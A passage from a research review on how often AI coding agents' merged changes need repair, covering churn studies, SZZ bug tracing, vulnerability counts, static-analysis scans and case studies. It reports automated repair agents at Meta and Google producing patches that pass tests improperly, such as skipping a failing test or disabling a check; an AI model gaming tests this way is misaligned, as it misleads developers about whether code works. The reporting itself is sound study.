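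After correcting for the language models' errors, the researchers estimated that bug fixes made up about 24% of the commits that changed code in each of the three groups. In the hand-labelled commits, the share was higher for human-supervised agents (28.1%) than for people (21.1%), but the difference was not significant after correction for testing two groups, and it did not appear in the commits without hand labels. These shares show why code was changed but don't measure how often a line needs repair. If projects changed one group's code twice as often, an equal share of bug fixes would mean twice as many repairs.

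### Five published designs on the same data

Rahman and colleagues also re-ran studies by Popescu and colleagues and by Sawada and colleagues. Popescu and colleagues examined commits from five agents and from people, and checked whether the added lines were still unchanged three days, one week and three weeks later. Human commits kept all their added lines more often than any agent's commits did, though the differences were small. Sawada and colleagues followed files that agents and people had created in AIDev PRs. They found that developers most often changed agent-created files to extend features and human-created files to fix bugs, and that people did about 83% of the later work on agent-created files.

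The re-runs only approximate the original designs.

| Study | Published result | Result on Rahman and colleagues' data | Effect of another choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popescu and colleagues | People's lines last longer than every agent's | After three weeks, 91.7% of human lines are unchanged, 88.6% of Devin's, 81.8% of Claude Code's, 93.2% of Codex's and 96.1% of Copilot's | Within repositories, only Copilot differs, and its lines last longer |
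| Sawada and colleagues | People do about 83% of later work on agents' files | People do 88.2% | The share varies with the unit and the time watched |
| Xia and Miller | Similar overall rate of change, more repairs to agent lines | Similar overall rate of change (hazard ratio 0.92) | Ratio for repairs is 0.68 with keyword labels and 1.37 with language-model labels |
| Kraishan | Claude Code has the lowest churn, Copilot is below people | Copilot slightly below people, Claude Code slightly above | Allowing for repository, no agent clearly differs |
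| Takerngsaksiri and colleagues | Agent PRs need more verified fixes | Agent PRs no more likely to change at all | Devin's PRs change more often than people's overall, but less often in shared repositories |

Rahman and colleagues somewhat overstate their case when they conclude that a single choice changes the main result of each design. People still do most of the maintenance however it is counted, and a finding that loses statistical significance in a smaller comparison has not been reversed. The last row doesn't test Takerngsaksiri and colleagues' result, because a line can be changed for reasons other than repair.

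The ratio for repairs in the table is 0.68 with the keyword rules and 1.37 with the language models. Neither differs significantly from 1, so the re-run neither confirms nor refutes Xia and Miller's estimate of 1.49. But the language models' labels matched human judgement much better than the keyword rules' labels did, and their ratio is closer to Xia and Miller's. Xia and Miller's own program had also matched hand labels far better than these keyword rules. The re-run is therefore a reason to treat their result as uncertain, but not to assume that a labelling error produced it.

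The within-repository comparison is a bigger problem for Popescu and colleagues, because developers may use Claude Code mostly in young projects where all code gets rewritten quickly. There is too little data to tell, since only 13 repositories contained both Claude Code's lines and human ones.

### Who maintains agent code

Sawada and colleagues found that people do most of the maintenance, which appears to conflict with Takerngsaksiri and colleagues' finding that the agent that wrote a PR usually fixes it. In Rahman and colleagues' data, people made 87.7% of the commits that changed agent code. The agents' share depended on what the researchers counted and over what period. Agents made 14.3% of the commits that changed Devin's code over the full period, but 25.5% of the follow-up PRs in the first 30 days. The agents' share never exceeded about 30%, whichever unit or time limit the researchers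 used.

Both findings can be true because Takerngsaksiri and colleagues counted only verified fixes. Agents could make most of the small repairs to agent-written code while people make most of the other changes. Missing human pull requests probably also inflated the agents' share of the fixes.

The 87.7% human share may in turn be too high, because Rahman and colleagues identified agents mainly by the account that made the commit, and Codex doesn't sign its commits. Codex opened 491 of the 1,055 PRs from human-supervised agents, yet Copilot made 151 of the 166 changes to those agents' code that the study could attribute to an agent. Developers probably committed much of Codex's later work under their own names. Counting commits that name an agent as co-author lowers the human share to 83.7%, but still misses agents that leave no signature.

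### Churn and wrong fixes

Agents often change their own code because the work isn't finished. Half of Devin's changes to its own code came within 2.8 days of the merge. One of the researchers read 20 of them and found that 14 belonged to the original work. Seven of those continued the same feature or fix, and the other seven were the next step in a series of similar PRs. Some of these may have repaired mistakes, but a team that merges a task in small steps will rewrite its code just as quickly when every step is correct. Copilot returned to its code after a median of 42 days, and 14 of the 20 changes in its sample were later maintenance.

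Developers also rewrite code because they are working on that part of the program. In their first study, Rahman and colleagues tried to predict which files from agent PRs would change again. Given one file that later changed and one that didn't, a model based on the code ranked them correctly about 70% of the time. A simpler model based only on each file's size and number of recent changes did better, at about 78%.

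A wrong line can also last for years if it is in code that nobody edits. Suppose the web shop's developers rewrite a correct discount calculation every few weeks as marketing changes its offers, while nobody opens the order export file. The discount code would have high churn, and a study of code survival would count the four unchanged lines in the export that drop orders without a phone number as agent code that lasts.

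## Tracing bugs and vulnerabilities back to merged AI changes

When someone repairs a line like that, SZZ can trace the repair to the change that wrote the line. The method is named after Śliwerski, Zimmermann and Zeller, who published the original version in 2005. Because it starts from repairs, SZZ excludes most of the ordinary rewriting counted as churn, and it has no 30-day limit. Two 2026 studies used SZZ or a simpler version to compare AI-written changes with human ones. Both linked fewer bugs to the AI-written changes, whereas Takerngsaksiri et al. and Xia and Miller had found that agents' work needed more repairs.

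### SZZ on a short history

Suppose the file that holds the web shop's order export has a history of four commits.

| Date | Author | Commit message | What the commit did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 February | Maria | "Add order export" | Wrote the export |
| 10 June | Coding agent | "Fix crash on blank phone number" | Added four lines that skip orders without a phone number |
| 2 September | Maria | "Add gift messages" | Added eight lines elsewhere in the file |
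| 14 November | Tom | "Fix missing orders in export" | Replaced the agent's four lines with one that leaves the phone field empty |

To find out where the missing orders came from, a researcher using SZZ would do the following:

1. Search the commit messages for words such as "fix" or "bug", which turns up Tom's commit.
2. List the old lines that Tom's commit deleted or changed, which are the agent's four.
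3. Run git blame on the version just before Tom's commit, to see which commit last changed each of those lines. All four lead to the agent's commit of 10 June.
4. Label that commit "bug-inducing", and count the PR that contained it.

Researchers who have the original bug report can also rule out any commit made after the report's date as the cause, since the bug already existed by then.

### Where the tracing goes wrong

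The agent's June commit is also a bug fix, because it stopped a crash that Maria's February code had caused. But it only added lines, so SZZ has no old line to trace and doesn't connect the crash to Maria's commit. This happens whenever the original mistake was an omission and the fix only adds what was missing.

Higo, Kondo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *SZZBench* by running four SZZ tools, in nine configurations, on 279 artificial histories in which they had planted the bugs. In 14 of these histories, the bug came from an omission or deletion and the fix only added code. No configuration returned any commit for those 14.

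Other small changes to the web shop's history would make SZZ attribute the bug to the wrong person. If Maria had re-indented the whole file in September, git blame would show her as the last to change the agent's lines. Some versions of SZZ ignore changes in spacing, but renaming a variable could still cause the same error. If Tom had corrected a currency symbol in the same commit as the fix for the missing orders, SZZ would trace that line too and attribute the bug to whoever wrote it. Programmers call a commit that mixes unrelated changes "tangled".

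The keyword search also introduces errors. It can mistake "Fix typo in the manual" for a bug fix and miss a real one such as "Stop dropping orders without phone numbers." *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* reports that, in a checked sample of 288 commits, 91% of the commits its keywords flagged were real fixes, and the keywords found 82% of all the real fixes.

Sometimes a bug's cause is in a file that the repair doesn't change. For example, a developer may rename a function and forget to update another file that uses it. The repair then changes that other file, whose history doesn't include the renaming. *Rethinking SZZ Search Strategies* (Kondo, Kondo and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Lyu and colleagues that more than 13% of bug-inducing commits in the Linux kernel shared no file with their repairs.

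It can also be unclear which commit to blame. In four of the bugs that Kondo and colleagues examined, one commit contained a hidden fault and a later one triggered it by using the code in a new way. A reviewer who approved the first commit may have seen code that worked correctly everywhere the project used it at the time. Counting that approval as a mistake would be harsh, but SZZ cannot distinguish it from a real reviewing mistake.

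### Error rates

Kondo and colleagues used 79 bug fixes in Java code to measure how often these problems matter in real projects. In the commit message for each fix, the developer had named the earlier commit that caused the bug. The researchers removed these references and tested whether ten existing methods and the coding agent Claude Code could identify that commit. In the table, precision is the share of the commits a method identified that had caused a bug, and recall is the share of the bug-causing commits that it identified.

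| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Basic SZZ | 28% | 66% |
| SZZ that ignores cosmetic changes | 26% | 60% |
| SZZ that keeps only the most recent suspect | 54% | 47% |
| SZZ with a language model choosing which lines to trace | 62% | 59% |
| Claude Code, searching as it likes | 77% | 78% |

Basic SZZ flagged 186 commits, and 52 of them were at fault. Claude Code did much better with a different approach. It usually read the commit messages, picked out suspicious commits and inspected their changes, and it rarely used git blame.

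In 22 of the 79 cases, Claude Code's answer differed from the developer's at least once in three attempts. Two of the researchers reviewed these cases and judged that Claude Code was wrong in six, the developer's answer was wrong in seven, and the other nine were ambiguous or incomplete. After they corrected or removed the disputed cases, Claude Code's precision and recall both rose to 94%. That figure is probably too high, because the researchers rechecked only the cases where the answers differed. Any case where Claude Code and the developer made the same mistake still counts as a success.

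The field study of agent PRs described below used an older tool, PyDriller. Rosa and colleagues had measured its precision at 39% and its recall at 67%. On Higo and colleagues' artificial histories, it was right on 161 of 279, only one more than a rule that always picks the second commit. Both were right on only 97 of them. Higo and colleagues caution that their histories isolate particular difficulties and can't measure a tool's accuracy on real projects.

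Errors this large can hide a difference between agents and people even when they affect both groups equally. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 human changes and 200 of 1,000 agent changes introduced a bug. A tool with 67% recall finds 67 and 134 of them. If its precision is 39%, it also wrongly flags about 314 changes that introduced no bug. If these are evenly split, the tool flags about 224 human changes and 291 agent changes, so a doubling looks like a 30% increase. None of these tests measured accuracy separately for agent-written and human-written code, so the error rates may also differ between the two groups.

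### Agent and human PRs in Python projects

In *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026) used PyDriller to compare merged agent and human PRs. They started from AIDev's list of Python repositories with more than 100 stars and collected newer PRs, up to 20 November 2025, from 489 of them. Codex opened three quarters of the merged agent PRs.

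The study divided the time between each repository's first and last agent PR into four equal periods. From each period, it randomly drew equal numbers of merged agent and human PRs, leaving out periods that had only one kind. This gave 2,275 PRs in each group, from the same projects at about the same times. A PR counted as bug-inducing if SZZ traced a bug to at least one of its commits.

The share of bug-inducing PRs was lower for agents than for humans in every quarter. The paper gives these shares only in a chart, alongside the following test results.

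| Quarter of the repository's agent use | p-value for the difference | Cramér's V |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.560 | 0.015 |
| Second | 0.110 | 0.060 |
| Third | 0.175 | 0.041 |
| Fourth | 0.021 | 0.068 |

Only the fourth quarter shows a significant difference on its own, but all four differences are in the same direction, and combining the p-values with Stouffer's method gives a combined p-value below 0.01. The overall pattern is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, although both the combined and separate tests treat PRs from the same repository as independent.

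Mazloomzadeh and colleagues describe the differences as negligible, based on Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one. When an event is uncommon, though, a small V can correspond to a sizeable relative difference, so V alone doesn't establish that the difference is too small to matter. If 12% of human PRs and 8% of agent PRs were bug-inducing, V would be 0.067, nearly the same as in the fourth quarter, although the human share would be 1.5 times the agent share. The odds ratio would be 0.64, about as far below 1 as Takerngsaksiri and colleagues' 1.62 is above it. If the shares were close to one half, the same V would mean a gap of only 53% to 47%.

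The lower share for agents may reflect easier work. Agents in these repositories most often worked on documentation, dependency updates and tests, and the bug comparison doesn't adjust for the type of task. For example, suppose 50 of 100 agent PRs change only documentation and 6 of the other 50 introduce a bug, while 20 of 100 human PRs change only documentation and 8 of the other 80 introduce a bug. Agents would then have a lower share of buggy PRs overall (6% against 8%), but a higher share among PRs that change code (12% against 10%).

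The share of bug-inducing agent PRs fell sharply between the second and third quarters. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues suggest that developers had learned to work with the agents, or that the agents had improved. But developers had less time to notice and fix bugs from later PRs before the data ended, and the paper describes no fixed observation window. That alone would have lowered the share. The comparison between agents and people is safer because PRs from both groups in the same quarter had roughly the same follow-up time.

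### AI commits before human bug fixes

The census in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* covers 180 million repositories on GitHub and other sites. It identifies AI work mainly from marks in commits, such as a co-author line, so its mix of agents differs from AIDev's. Codex opened more than 800,000 of the PRs in AIDev, but the census found only 843 commits marked as Codex's up to late 2025. Projects often combine a PR's commits into one when they merge it, which can erase the agent's name. Claude Code opened about 5,100 PRs in AIDev, but the census found 850,157 commits marked as its work.

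The census's results on code quality therefore concern Claude Code and two open-source agents, OpenHands and Aider, that leave marks in the commits themselves. Developers often run such tools on their own machines and may add the code to the project without opening a PR. Some of these changes entered the main code without review.

The census had tens of millions of bug fixes to trace, so it used the same-file rule as a shortcut. For each bug fix by a person, it checked whether an AI agent had written the previous commit to that file. In the web shop's history, the commit before Tom's repair is Maria's, from September. The shortcut would attribute the missing orders to her gift messages because it doesn't check which lines Tom changed.

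For each AI agent, the census then divided the share of human bug fixes that came right after one of the agent's commits by the agent's share of all commits in the project. The ratios were 0.33 for Claude Code, 0.38 for OpenHands and 0.56 for Aider. In a project where Claude Code wrote 30% of the commits, a ratio of 0.33 means that about 10% of human bug fixes came right after one of its commits, compared with 30% at a ratio of 1.

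The shortcut agreed closely with line tracing, but this is weak evidence for the shortcut because almost all of the 357 test cases were human commits. The shortcut attributed about seven cases to AI and line tracing about four, so line tracing confirmed at most four of the seven. The paper infers from this that the true ratios are even lower, but seven cases are too few to tell.

Gaps in the data are a more serious problem. The dataset behind the census lacks 15% to 46% of the commits made after the periods the census compares. If the true previous commit is missing, the shortcut picks an older one. Because agents are recent, the older commit is more likely to be a person's, which would lower the ratios. The paper calls the ratios its weakest evidence on code quality.

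Its other measures are mixed. Claude Code's commits were reverted less often than human commits in the same projects (1.1% against 1.6%) and Aider's much less often (0.17% against 0.90%), but OpenHands' were reverted more often (1.38% against 1.03%). In 18 of 20 projects that adopted Claude Code, bug fixes made up a larger share of commits afterwards, with a median rise of 9.9 percentage points. Developers may have been using Claude Code to clear old bugs, or they may have had more new bugs to fix.

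### Why tracing and follow-up fixes disagree

The ratios may be low mainly because the census counts only repairs made by people. In Takerngsaksiri and colleagues' data, people made 89% of the fixes to human PRs but only 27% of those to agent PRs.

A ratio of 0.33, the figure for Claude Code, can arise even if agents' commits need repair as often as people's. In a hypothetical project, agents write 10% of the commits and every commit is equally likely to need a repair. Of 1,000 repairs, 100 are to agents' commits, and people make 27 of those. The other 900 are to human commits, and people make 801 of those. So 27 of the 828 repairs made by people, or 3.3%, are to agents' commits. Dividing that by the agents' 10% share of commits gives 0.33.

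If half of the human fixes were missing, accounting for them would raise the 27% to about 43% and the ratio in the example to roughly 0.5. That is still within the range of the three published ratios, so those ratios are not evidence that these agents write safer code.

The files that agents work on can have the same effect. If an agent made 40% of a company's recent commits, all in a new mobile app, while people spent their time fixing old faults in a ten-year-old server program, few of those fixes would follow an agent's commit. The ratio would be well below 1, however bad the app was.

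Neither problem explains Mazloomzadeh and colleagues' result, since they counted repairs by anyone and compared PRs rather than shares of commits. Their count also includes the human repairs whose absence may have inflated Takerngsaksiri and colleagues' odds ratio. Easier tasks are a more likely explanation. However, Xia and Miller found an excess of bug fixes to agent lines after adjusting for file type. Agents could do more of the harmless work and still write source code that needs more repairs.

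The two approaches also differ in which repairs they include. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues included later PRs that completed unfinished work, but SZZ misses such PRs if they only add lines. For example, SZZ would not connect the second Base64 PR in dotnet/runtime to the agent's incomplete fix, because that PR left the agent's lines unchanged.

If agents are more prone than people to overlook unusual cases, SZZ will miss more of their mistakes. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues cite work by Tambon and colleagues, who examined 333 bugs in Python code from early AI tools. The two most common kinds were misunderstood requirements and missing corner cases. These results include no comparison with human-written code, and newer agents may have different weaknesses, so the bias is plausible, but nobody has measured it.

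Takerngsaksiri and colleagues' 30-day limit may also matter, since Mazloomzadeh and colleagues traced any repair made before their data ended. If faults in agents' code are found sooner than faults in people's code, a short search will show a larger difference than a long one. This is at most part of the explanation, because Xia and Miller still found more bug fixes to agent-written lines after 180 days.

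It is also possible that agents' merged PRs really do contain fewer bugs in some projects, because agents can test and correct their work before anyone else sees it. *Between the Commits* (Leith, 2026) examines the full session records of a 21,000-line program written entirely by Claude. In 14.3% of the cases where Claude generated code, its own tests caught an error before the commit, so those errors don't appear in the version history. But the study covers a single program, has no human comparison, and shows only the errors that the tests caught.

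Xia and Miller's result is the hardest of these to explain away, because neither missing repairs nor a different mix of file types can account for it. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues' contrary result is weaker evidence about the quality of agents' code because SZZ has low precision, but it still counts against a very large excess of bugs in agent PRs as a whole.

### From published vulnerabilities to AI-written commits

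Vulnerabilities are easier to trace than ordinary bugs because people document them more carefully. Disclosed vulnerabilities usually have a public advisory, and many also have a number in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue. Some advisories link to the commit that fixed the vulnerability, so researchers don't have to find it by searching for words like "fix".

Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* is a public website that traces such repairs back to AI tools. The name refers to "vibe coding", which means describing a program to an AI tool and letting it write the code. According to the site's own account of its method, Vibe Security Radar works as follows:

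1. It gathers advisories from public databases and looks for the commit that fixed each vulnerability.
2. A language model reads the fix to work out what the fault was and which files matter for security.
3. Git blame, run on those files only, identifies the commits that last changed the repaired lines.
4. The site checks each of these commits for the marks of 40 AI coding tools, such as a co-author line or a bot's email address.
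5. A language model judges whether each AI-marked commit really introduced the vulnerability. If it rejects all of them, the case is dropped.

This addresses two of SZZ's weaknesses: its unreliable keyword search and its tendency to blame unrelated lines. But a model makes the final judgement, and it can be wrong. According to the method page, the model is Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, which is lightweight and liable to misjudge borderline cases. According to the site's list of cases, however, GPT-5.4 did the verification.

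The site scanned 46,831 advisories and lists 78 vulnerabilities linked to AI-written code for the period from 1 May 2025 to 24 March 2026. Of these, 43 are rated high or critical.

One traced case is in pdfme, the PDF tool to which Devin contributed heavily. PDF files store much of their content in compressed form, and pdfme expanded it without adequate protection against "decompression bombs", small files that grow to an enormous size when unpacked. An attacker could send one to a server that runs pdfme and exhaust its memory. The site rates the fault as medium severity and attributes the code to Devin. Ordinary testing wouldn't include such a file, so a reviewer would have had to think of the attack to notice the problem. The entry doesn't record whether anyone reviewed the code before the project accepted it.

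### A count without a denominator

The site found a fix for only 24% of the 46,831 advisories, or about 11,200, and could not trace the rest. Among those it could trace, it recognises AI-written code only if the tool left a mark. Dividing 78 by 46,831 therefore does not give a reliable estimate of the share of vulnerabilities that AI causes, which would be 0.17%. Hanqing Zhao, one of the researchers, told The Register, in *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure*, that the count, then 74, should be treated as a lower bound and not as a ratio.

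He gave the example of OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant with more than 300 security advisories. The project appears to have relied heavily on AI-written code, but most of the marks of AI authorship are gone, and the researchers could confirm only about 20 cases. Those cases make up more than a quarter of the 74, so the total depends heavily on one project.

Even a complete count would not show how risky AI-written changes are without the number of such changes the same projects accepted, which the site doesn't report. The 78 cases are about 0.7% of the 11,200 advisories with a fix. If AI tools wrote 0.3% of the code changes in those projects, they were responsible for more than twice their share of the vulnerabilities, but if they wrote 5%, they were responsible for only about a seventh of their share.

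The same problem affects the trend. *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* (Infosecurity Magazine) reports that the monthly count rose nearly sixfold, from 6 in January 2026 to 15 in February and at least 35 in March. But AI-written code was also becoming more common. In the census of 180 million repositories, among projects with at least one marked AI commit, such commits rose about fourfold, from 1.6% of all non-bot activity in December 2025 to 6.7% in March 2026. The two series don't match month for month, because a vulnerability disclosed in March may have been in the code since the previous summer. Many of the vulnerabilities that projects accepted that spring would likewise not yet have appeared in the count.

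## Merged bug fixes examined after acceptance

Most of the figures so far, including the vulnerability counts, mix bug fixes with other changes. *Why Are AI Agent-Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (Alam, Mondal and Roy, 2026) covers only the 8,106 bug fixes among the agent PRs in the curated AIDev set. Projects had merged 5,267 of them (65.0%), closed 2,113 without merging (26.1%) and left 726 open (8.9%). The merge rate was 81.6% for Codex, 68.4% for Cursor, 57.4% for Claude Code, 42.9% for Devin and 42.4% for Copilot.

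Many PRs were closed for reasons other than a wrong fix. Two of the researchers read 326 of the closed PRs and recorded the main reason each was closed. Another PR had already solved the problem in 22.1% of them, and 9.2% closed automatically after inactivity. Failed tests were the main reason in 18.1%, and a wrong or incomplete fix in 15.3%. If that last share holds for all 2,113 closed PRs, projects rejected about 320 mainly because the fix was wrong or incomplete.

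That estimate is rough, because the sample doesn't look random. It contains 50 of Devin's PRs, but a random sample would have about 104. The reasons listed for Codex also add up to 108, although the sample has only 91 Codex PRs. Alam and colleagues did not check the 5,267 merged fixes for mistakes.

### New warnings after the merge

In *Beyond Bug Fixes*, Cynthia, Muttakin and Roy (2026) examined merged fixes with a program instead of human readers. For each of the 1,210 merged fixes from Python repositories in the same set, they scanned the project before and after the merge with SonarQube, which searches code for suspicious patterns without running it. They then counted the issues that appeared only in the second scan.

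Of the 1,210 PRs, 190 (15.7%) added at least one issue. Of the 1,190 new issues, 1,059 (89%) were "code smells", meaning code that may work correctly but is harder to read or maintain. The most common were repeated pieces of identical text (212 cases), functions with overly complex logic (157) and function inputs that the code never uses (114). Another 83 were security hotspots, places that a person should check for security problems. SonarQube found no vulnerabilities.

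SonarQube classed only 48 of the new issues (4%) as bugs, but it gave 41 of those its highest severity rating. Of the 48 bugs, 23 were calls that pass a function the wrong number of inputs, which makes a Python program stop with an error when it reaches the call. Sixteen of these calls came from Claude Code, which had only 15 PRs in the study. One of its PRs contained 35 new issues, so all 16 calls could be from that PR.

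| Agent | Merged Python fixes | Share with a new issue | New issues in total | Most in one PR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 949 | 13.2% | 456 | 30 |
| Copilot | 106 | 20.8% | 235 | 94 |
| Devin | 100 | 26.0% | 99 | 22 |
| Cursor | 40 | 22.5% | 331 | 233 |
| Claude Code | 15 | 53.3% | 69 | 35 |

Cursor's fixes added an average of 8.3 issues each, compared with 0.5 for Codex's, but a single PR accounts for 70% of Cursor's total. When Cynthia and colleagues divided each PR's issues by the number of lines it changed, the differences between agents were no longer statistically significant, although Cursor's median was still the highest. They conclude that the agents differ mainly in how much code they change.

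The comparison supports that conclusion less firmly than it seems to. More than three quarters of Cursor's PRs had no new issues, so its median across all 40 would be zero. A median above zero must therefore cover only the PRs with issues, nine for Cursor and eight for Claude Code. If the significance test used the same PRs, it could easily miss a large difference. The test also wouldn't explain why twice as many of Devin's fixes as Codex's had any issue, though size may be the reason for that too.

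The study has no human comparison group either. People fixing the same bugs might have repeated text and written complicated functions just as often.

### Why a warning doesn't mean that the fix failed

SonarQube doesn't use the bug report, so it can't check whether a change fixes the reported bug. The agent's fix to the web shop's order export would probably produce no warning. Its four lines are short and simple, and skipping an order is valid code, even though the order is then missing from the export. A better fix, which includes the order and leaves the phone field empty, might produce a warning because it repeats the words "phone number" one time too many.

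Some warnings do reveal code that fails. In librealsense, Intel's software for depth cameras, Copilot replaced a number in a test script with a named constant but never defined the constant, so the script stopped with an error. A maintainer added the definition about three weeks later. Copilot was tidying the script, not fixing a bug, but a bug fix can also contain a faulty line unrelated to the original bug. Such a change can fix that bug and still break something else.

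Checking whether a fix repaired its bug requires running the program under the conditions that caused the bug, or at least reading the fix alongside the bug report. Patel and colleagues took the first approach, running tests from later repairs on the code as earlier PRs had left it. Nobody has done this for a representative sample of merged agent fixes, so the 15.7% mostly measures how often accepted fixes make code harder to maintain.

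### How long the warnings last

The librealsense case comes from *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, in which Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) tracked such issues over time. They collected 302,579 commits with marks of Copilot, Claude, Cursor, Gemini or Devin from 6,299 GitHub repositories with at least 100 stars. The commits cover every kind of work, and the paper gives no separate result for bug fixes. As in the SonarQube study, the researchers scanned the code before and after each commit, but they used three other tools.

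About 9.1% of the commits added at least one issue, and 89.3% of the issues were code smells, almost the same share as in the merged Python fixes. Errors that can make a program fail were much rarer. The scans found 28,931, mostly undefined names, concentrated in 1,650 commits, or about 0.5% of the total. The AI commits removed slightly more existing code smells than they added, but they added more errors and security issues than they removed.

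Of the issues that Liu and colleagues could track, 22.7% were still in the latest version of the code. The share was 21.3% for issues less than three months old and 22.8% for those more than nine months old. Most issues that disappear therefore seem to do so early, while the rest can remain in the code for a long time. This comparison is only suggestive, because the older issues come from different commits, often in different projects.

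If a developer deletes a file, the study counts its issues as resolved. It also includes commits from every branch of each repository, including ones the project may never have merged. An issue on an abandoned branch would be missing from the latest version and so count as resolved. Both effects make 22.7% a low estimate of the share of issues in accepted code that remain.

Two of the researchers checked 99 issues the scans had flagged and found that 85.9% were real and that the automatic label for whether the issue had survived was right for 84.8%. The study has no comparison group of human-written commits because the researchers doubted they could find commits that were certain to be free of AI help.

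### What companies publish about automated repair

Companies that run their own repair agents can more easily measure wrong fixes, because they have the bug reports, the reviews and the records of later failures. Meta has used automated repair since at least 2018, when its SapFix tool proposed patches for engineers to approve. Its newer system, the Engineering Agent, starts work when a test fails in merged code. *Agentic Program Repair from Test Failures at Scale* (Maddila, Tait and colleagues, 2025) describes how the agent writes a patch, runs the tests and tries again if they fail. A second language model then judges the patch before an engineer reviews it.

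Meta added the second model because a patch can make a test pass in an inappropriate way. Engineers' labels agreed with the model on 86.7% of the patches it flagged as poor. Of the fixes the agent produced over three months, engineers reviewed 80% and merged 25.5%. These rates don't measure how many of the merged fixes later needed repair.

Google's FlowAgent works on changes before they merge. When a developer's unfinished change fails its tests, the agent has up to 30 minutes to read the error logs, edit the code and rerun the tests. If the tests pass, the developer sees a summary of the problem and can apply the fix with a click. *Catching Developers in the Flow* (Ziftci, Greene and colleagues, 2026) reports that FlowAgent has posted fixes on 295,508 changes since October 2025. Developers previewed 65,069 of those fixes and applied 28,554, or 43.9% of those previewed and 9.7% of those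 posted.

Before the launch, three experienced developers examined FlowAgent's fixes for 195 test failures. They judged 131 (67%) correct and the other 64 wrong or not quite right. The reviewers didn't own the code, so they may have misjudged some cases. But the example fixes that developers later declined to apply are plainly bad. One told the test system to skip the failing test, and another wrapped a check so that its failure had no effect. A third required a count to be above 2 when it should have required exactly 3.

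FlowAgent's instructions include changing a test's expected value as one possible repair. This is right when the developer meant to change the program's behaviour and the test is out of date. But if the new code is wrong, changing the expected value makes the test pass despite the bug, and the developer has to notice that it should have failed.

If developers had applied fixes at random, roughly 9,400 of the 28,554 would be wrong or inexact. They presumably chose better than that, and they can still edit a fix before a colleague reviews the whole change. Ziftci and colleagues publish only acceptance figures, with no data on what happened after merging, so nobody outside Google can tell how many bad fixes were merged.

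*Evaluating Agent-based Program Repair at Google* (2025), an earlier study, also found a large gap between passing the tests and being correct. It tried an agent called Passerine on past bugs. For bugs reported by automated tools, Passerine produced a patch that passed the tests in 73% of cases, but a valid patch in only 43%. For bugs reported by people, the figures were 25.6% and 17.9%. So among bugs with a patch that passed the tests, 41% of those reported by tools and 30% of those reported by people had no valid patch. These rates are close to the one third of FlowAgent's fixes that the experts didn't accept as correct.

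Both results describe the fixes reviewers would see rather than the ones they accepted. Microsoft's count of reverts in dotnet/runtime covers merged changes, but it isn't limited to bug fixes. None of these companies has published the share of its accepted AI-written bug fixes that turned out to be wrong.

### A dropped marker in the Linux kernel

In June 2025, the Linux developer Sasha Levin told a conference that a language model had written all of a patch merged under his name for version 6.15, including its description. The patch changed how the kernel's tracing code sets up a hash table, a structure for finding entries quickly. According to *Supporting kernel development with large language models* (Corbet, 2025), Levin had reviewed and tested the patch, and he presented it as an example of the small, well-defined tasks that language models do well.

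On the day LWN published Corbet's article, about a month after version 6.15 came out, a reader noticed that the patch had dropped a marker called `__read_mostly`. The marker is a request to store the table among data that rarely changes, which can make the kernel slightly faster. A standard way of setting up the table would have kept the marker. Another reader thought the removal made little difference and might even be an improvement, but he considered it a mistake because the patch's description didn't mention it.

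In *No disclosure for LLM-generated patch?*, Levin, commenting as sashal (2025), agreed that the patch had an issue, which he had missed even though he wrote the code for the standard hash table. The maintainer who merged the patch, commenting as nevets (2025), missed it because he thought Levin had written the patch and wouldn't have removed the marker without mentioning it. He learned from the article that a language model wrote the patch, and said he would have looked more closely if he had known.

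The patch wasn't a bug fix in the usual sense. Its flaw was too small to bother users, so it may never lead to a revert or a repair. People noticed the flaw only because Levin had publicly singled out the patch.

### An undefined variable in Firecrawl

Devin's faulty change to Firecrawl, a popular tool for collecting text from websites, had a more serious effect. Liu and colleagues found it among the issues their scans flagged. The commit message describes the change as a fix that undoes accidental edits to a caching setting. But in one function, Devin passed on an undefined variable, `cache`, so the function would fail when called.

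A maintainer removed the variable 42 days later. Liu and colleagues don't report who approved Devin's change or how the maintainer found the fault. A 30-day search for follow-up fixes would miss this correction.

Static analysis can catch this sort of mistake. A check for undefined names before the merge would have exposed it without anyone running the program, but no such check would detect the web shop's missing orders.

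### A repair that needed repairing in rsync

The record is fuller for rsync, a widely used program for copying files between computers. In *rsync 3.4.3 released*, Tridgell (2026), who maintains the program, announced fixes for six security vulnerabilities on 20 May. Users soon found that the release had broken some ordinary uses. In one setup, an rsync server could no longer send any files. Linuxiac's *Rsync 3.4.3 Regressions Trigger Debate Over AI-Assisted Code* reports that Tridgell confirmed using AI tools for some of the work, including Claude for parts of a new test suite. That doesn't establish that Claude caused the faults.

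Claude's involvement is clearer in one of the repairs that followed, which Tridgell (2026) committed on 24 May with Claude Opus 4.7 listed as a co-author. rsync can resume an interrupted transfer from a partly copied file, but this failed if the user had specified the full path of the folder for such files. On every attempt, rsync would report that the copy had failed its check, even though the data was correct. The commit message includes thanks to the user who reported the problem but does not list a separate reviewer.

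The fix made resuming work again and added a safety check. To save time, rsync's sender can tell the receiver to reuse a block of data from an older copy of the file. If the receiver hasn't opened an older copy, the new check stops the transfer and displays an error with the file's name. But when the receiver is only discarding the incoming data, for instance because it can't write to the destination folder, it has neither an older copy nor a file name, so the attempt to display the name crashed the program. Before the fix, rsync had ignored the block.

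A contributor, pterror, corrected this on 5 June, twelve days after the faulty fix, by applying the check only when the receiver is writing a file. He kept the rest of the earlier fix. In the commit message, he identifies the earlier commit and explains that ordinary transfers could trigger the crash, but he does not say how the crash was discovered.

The crash probably never reached an official release, because it arose after version 3.4.3 and pterror fixed it before 3.4.4. Tridgell released 3.4.4 on 8 June, 19 days after 3.4.3. In *rsync 3.4.4 released, regression fixes*, Tridgell (2026) apologised for the faults in 3.4.3 and invited more people to test the next release in advance.

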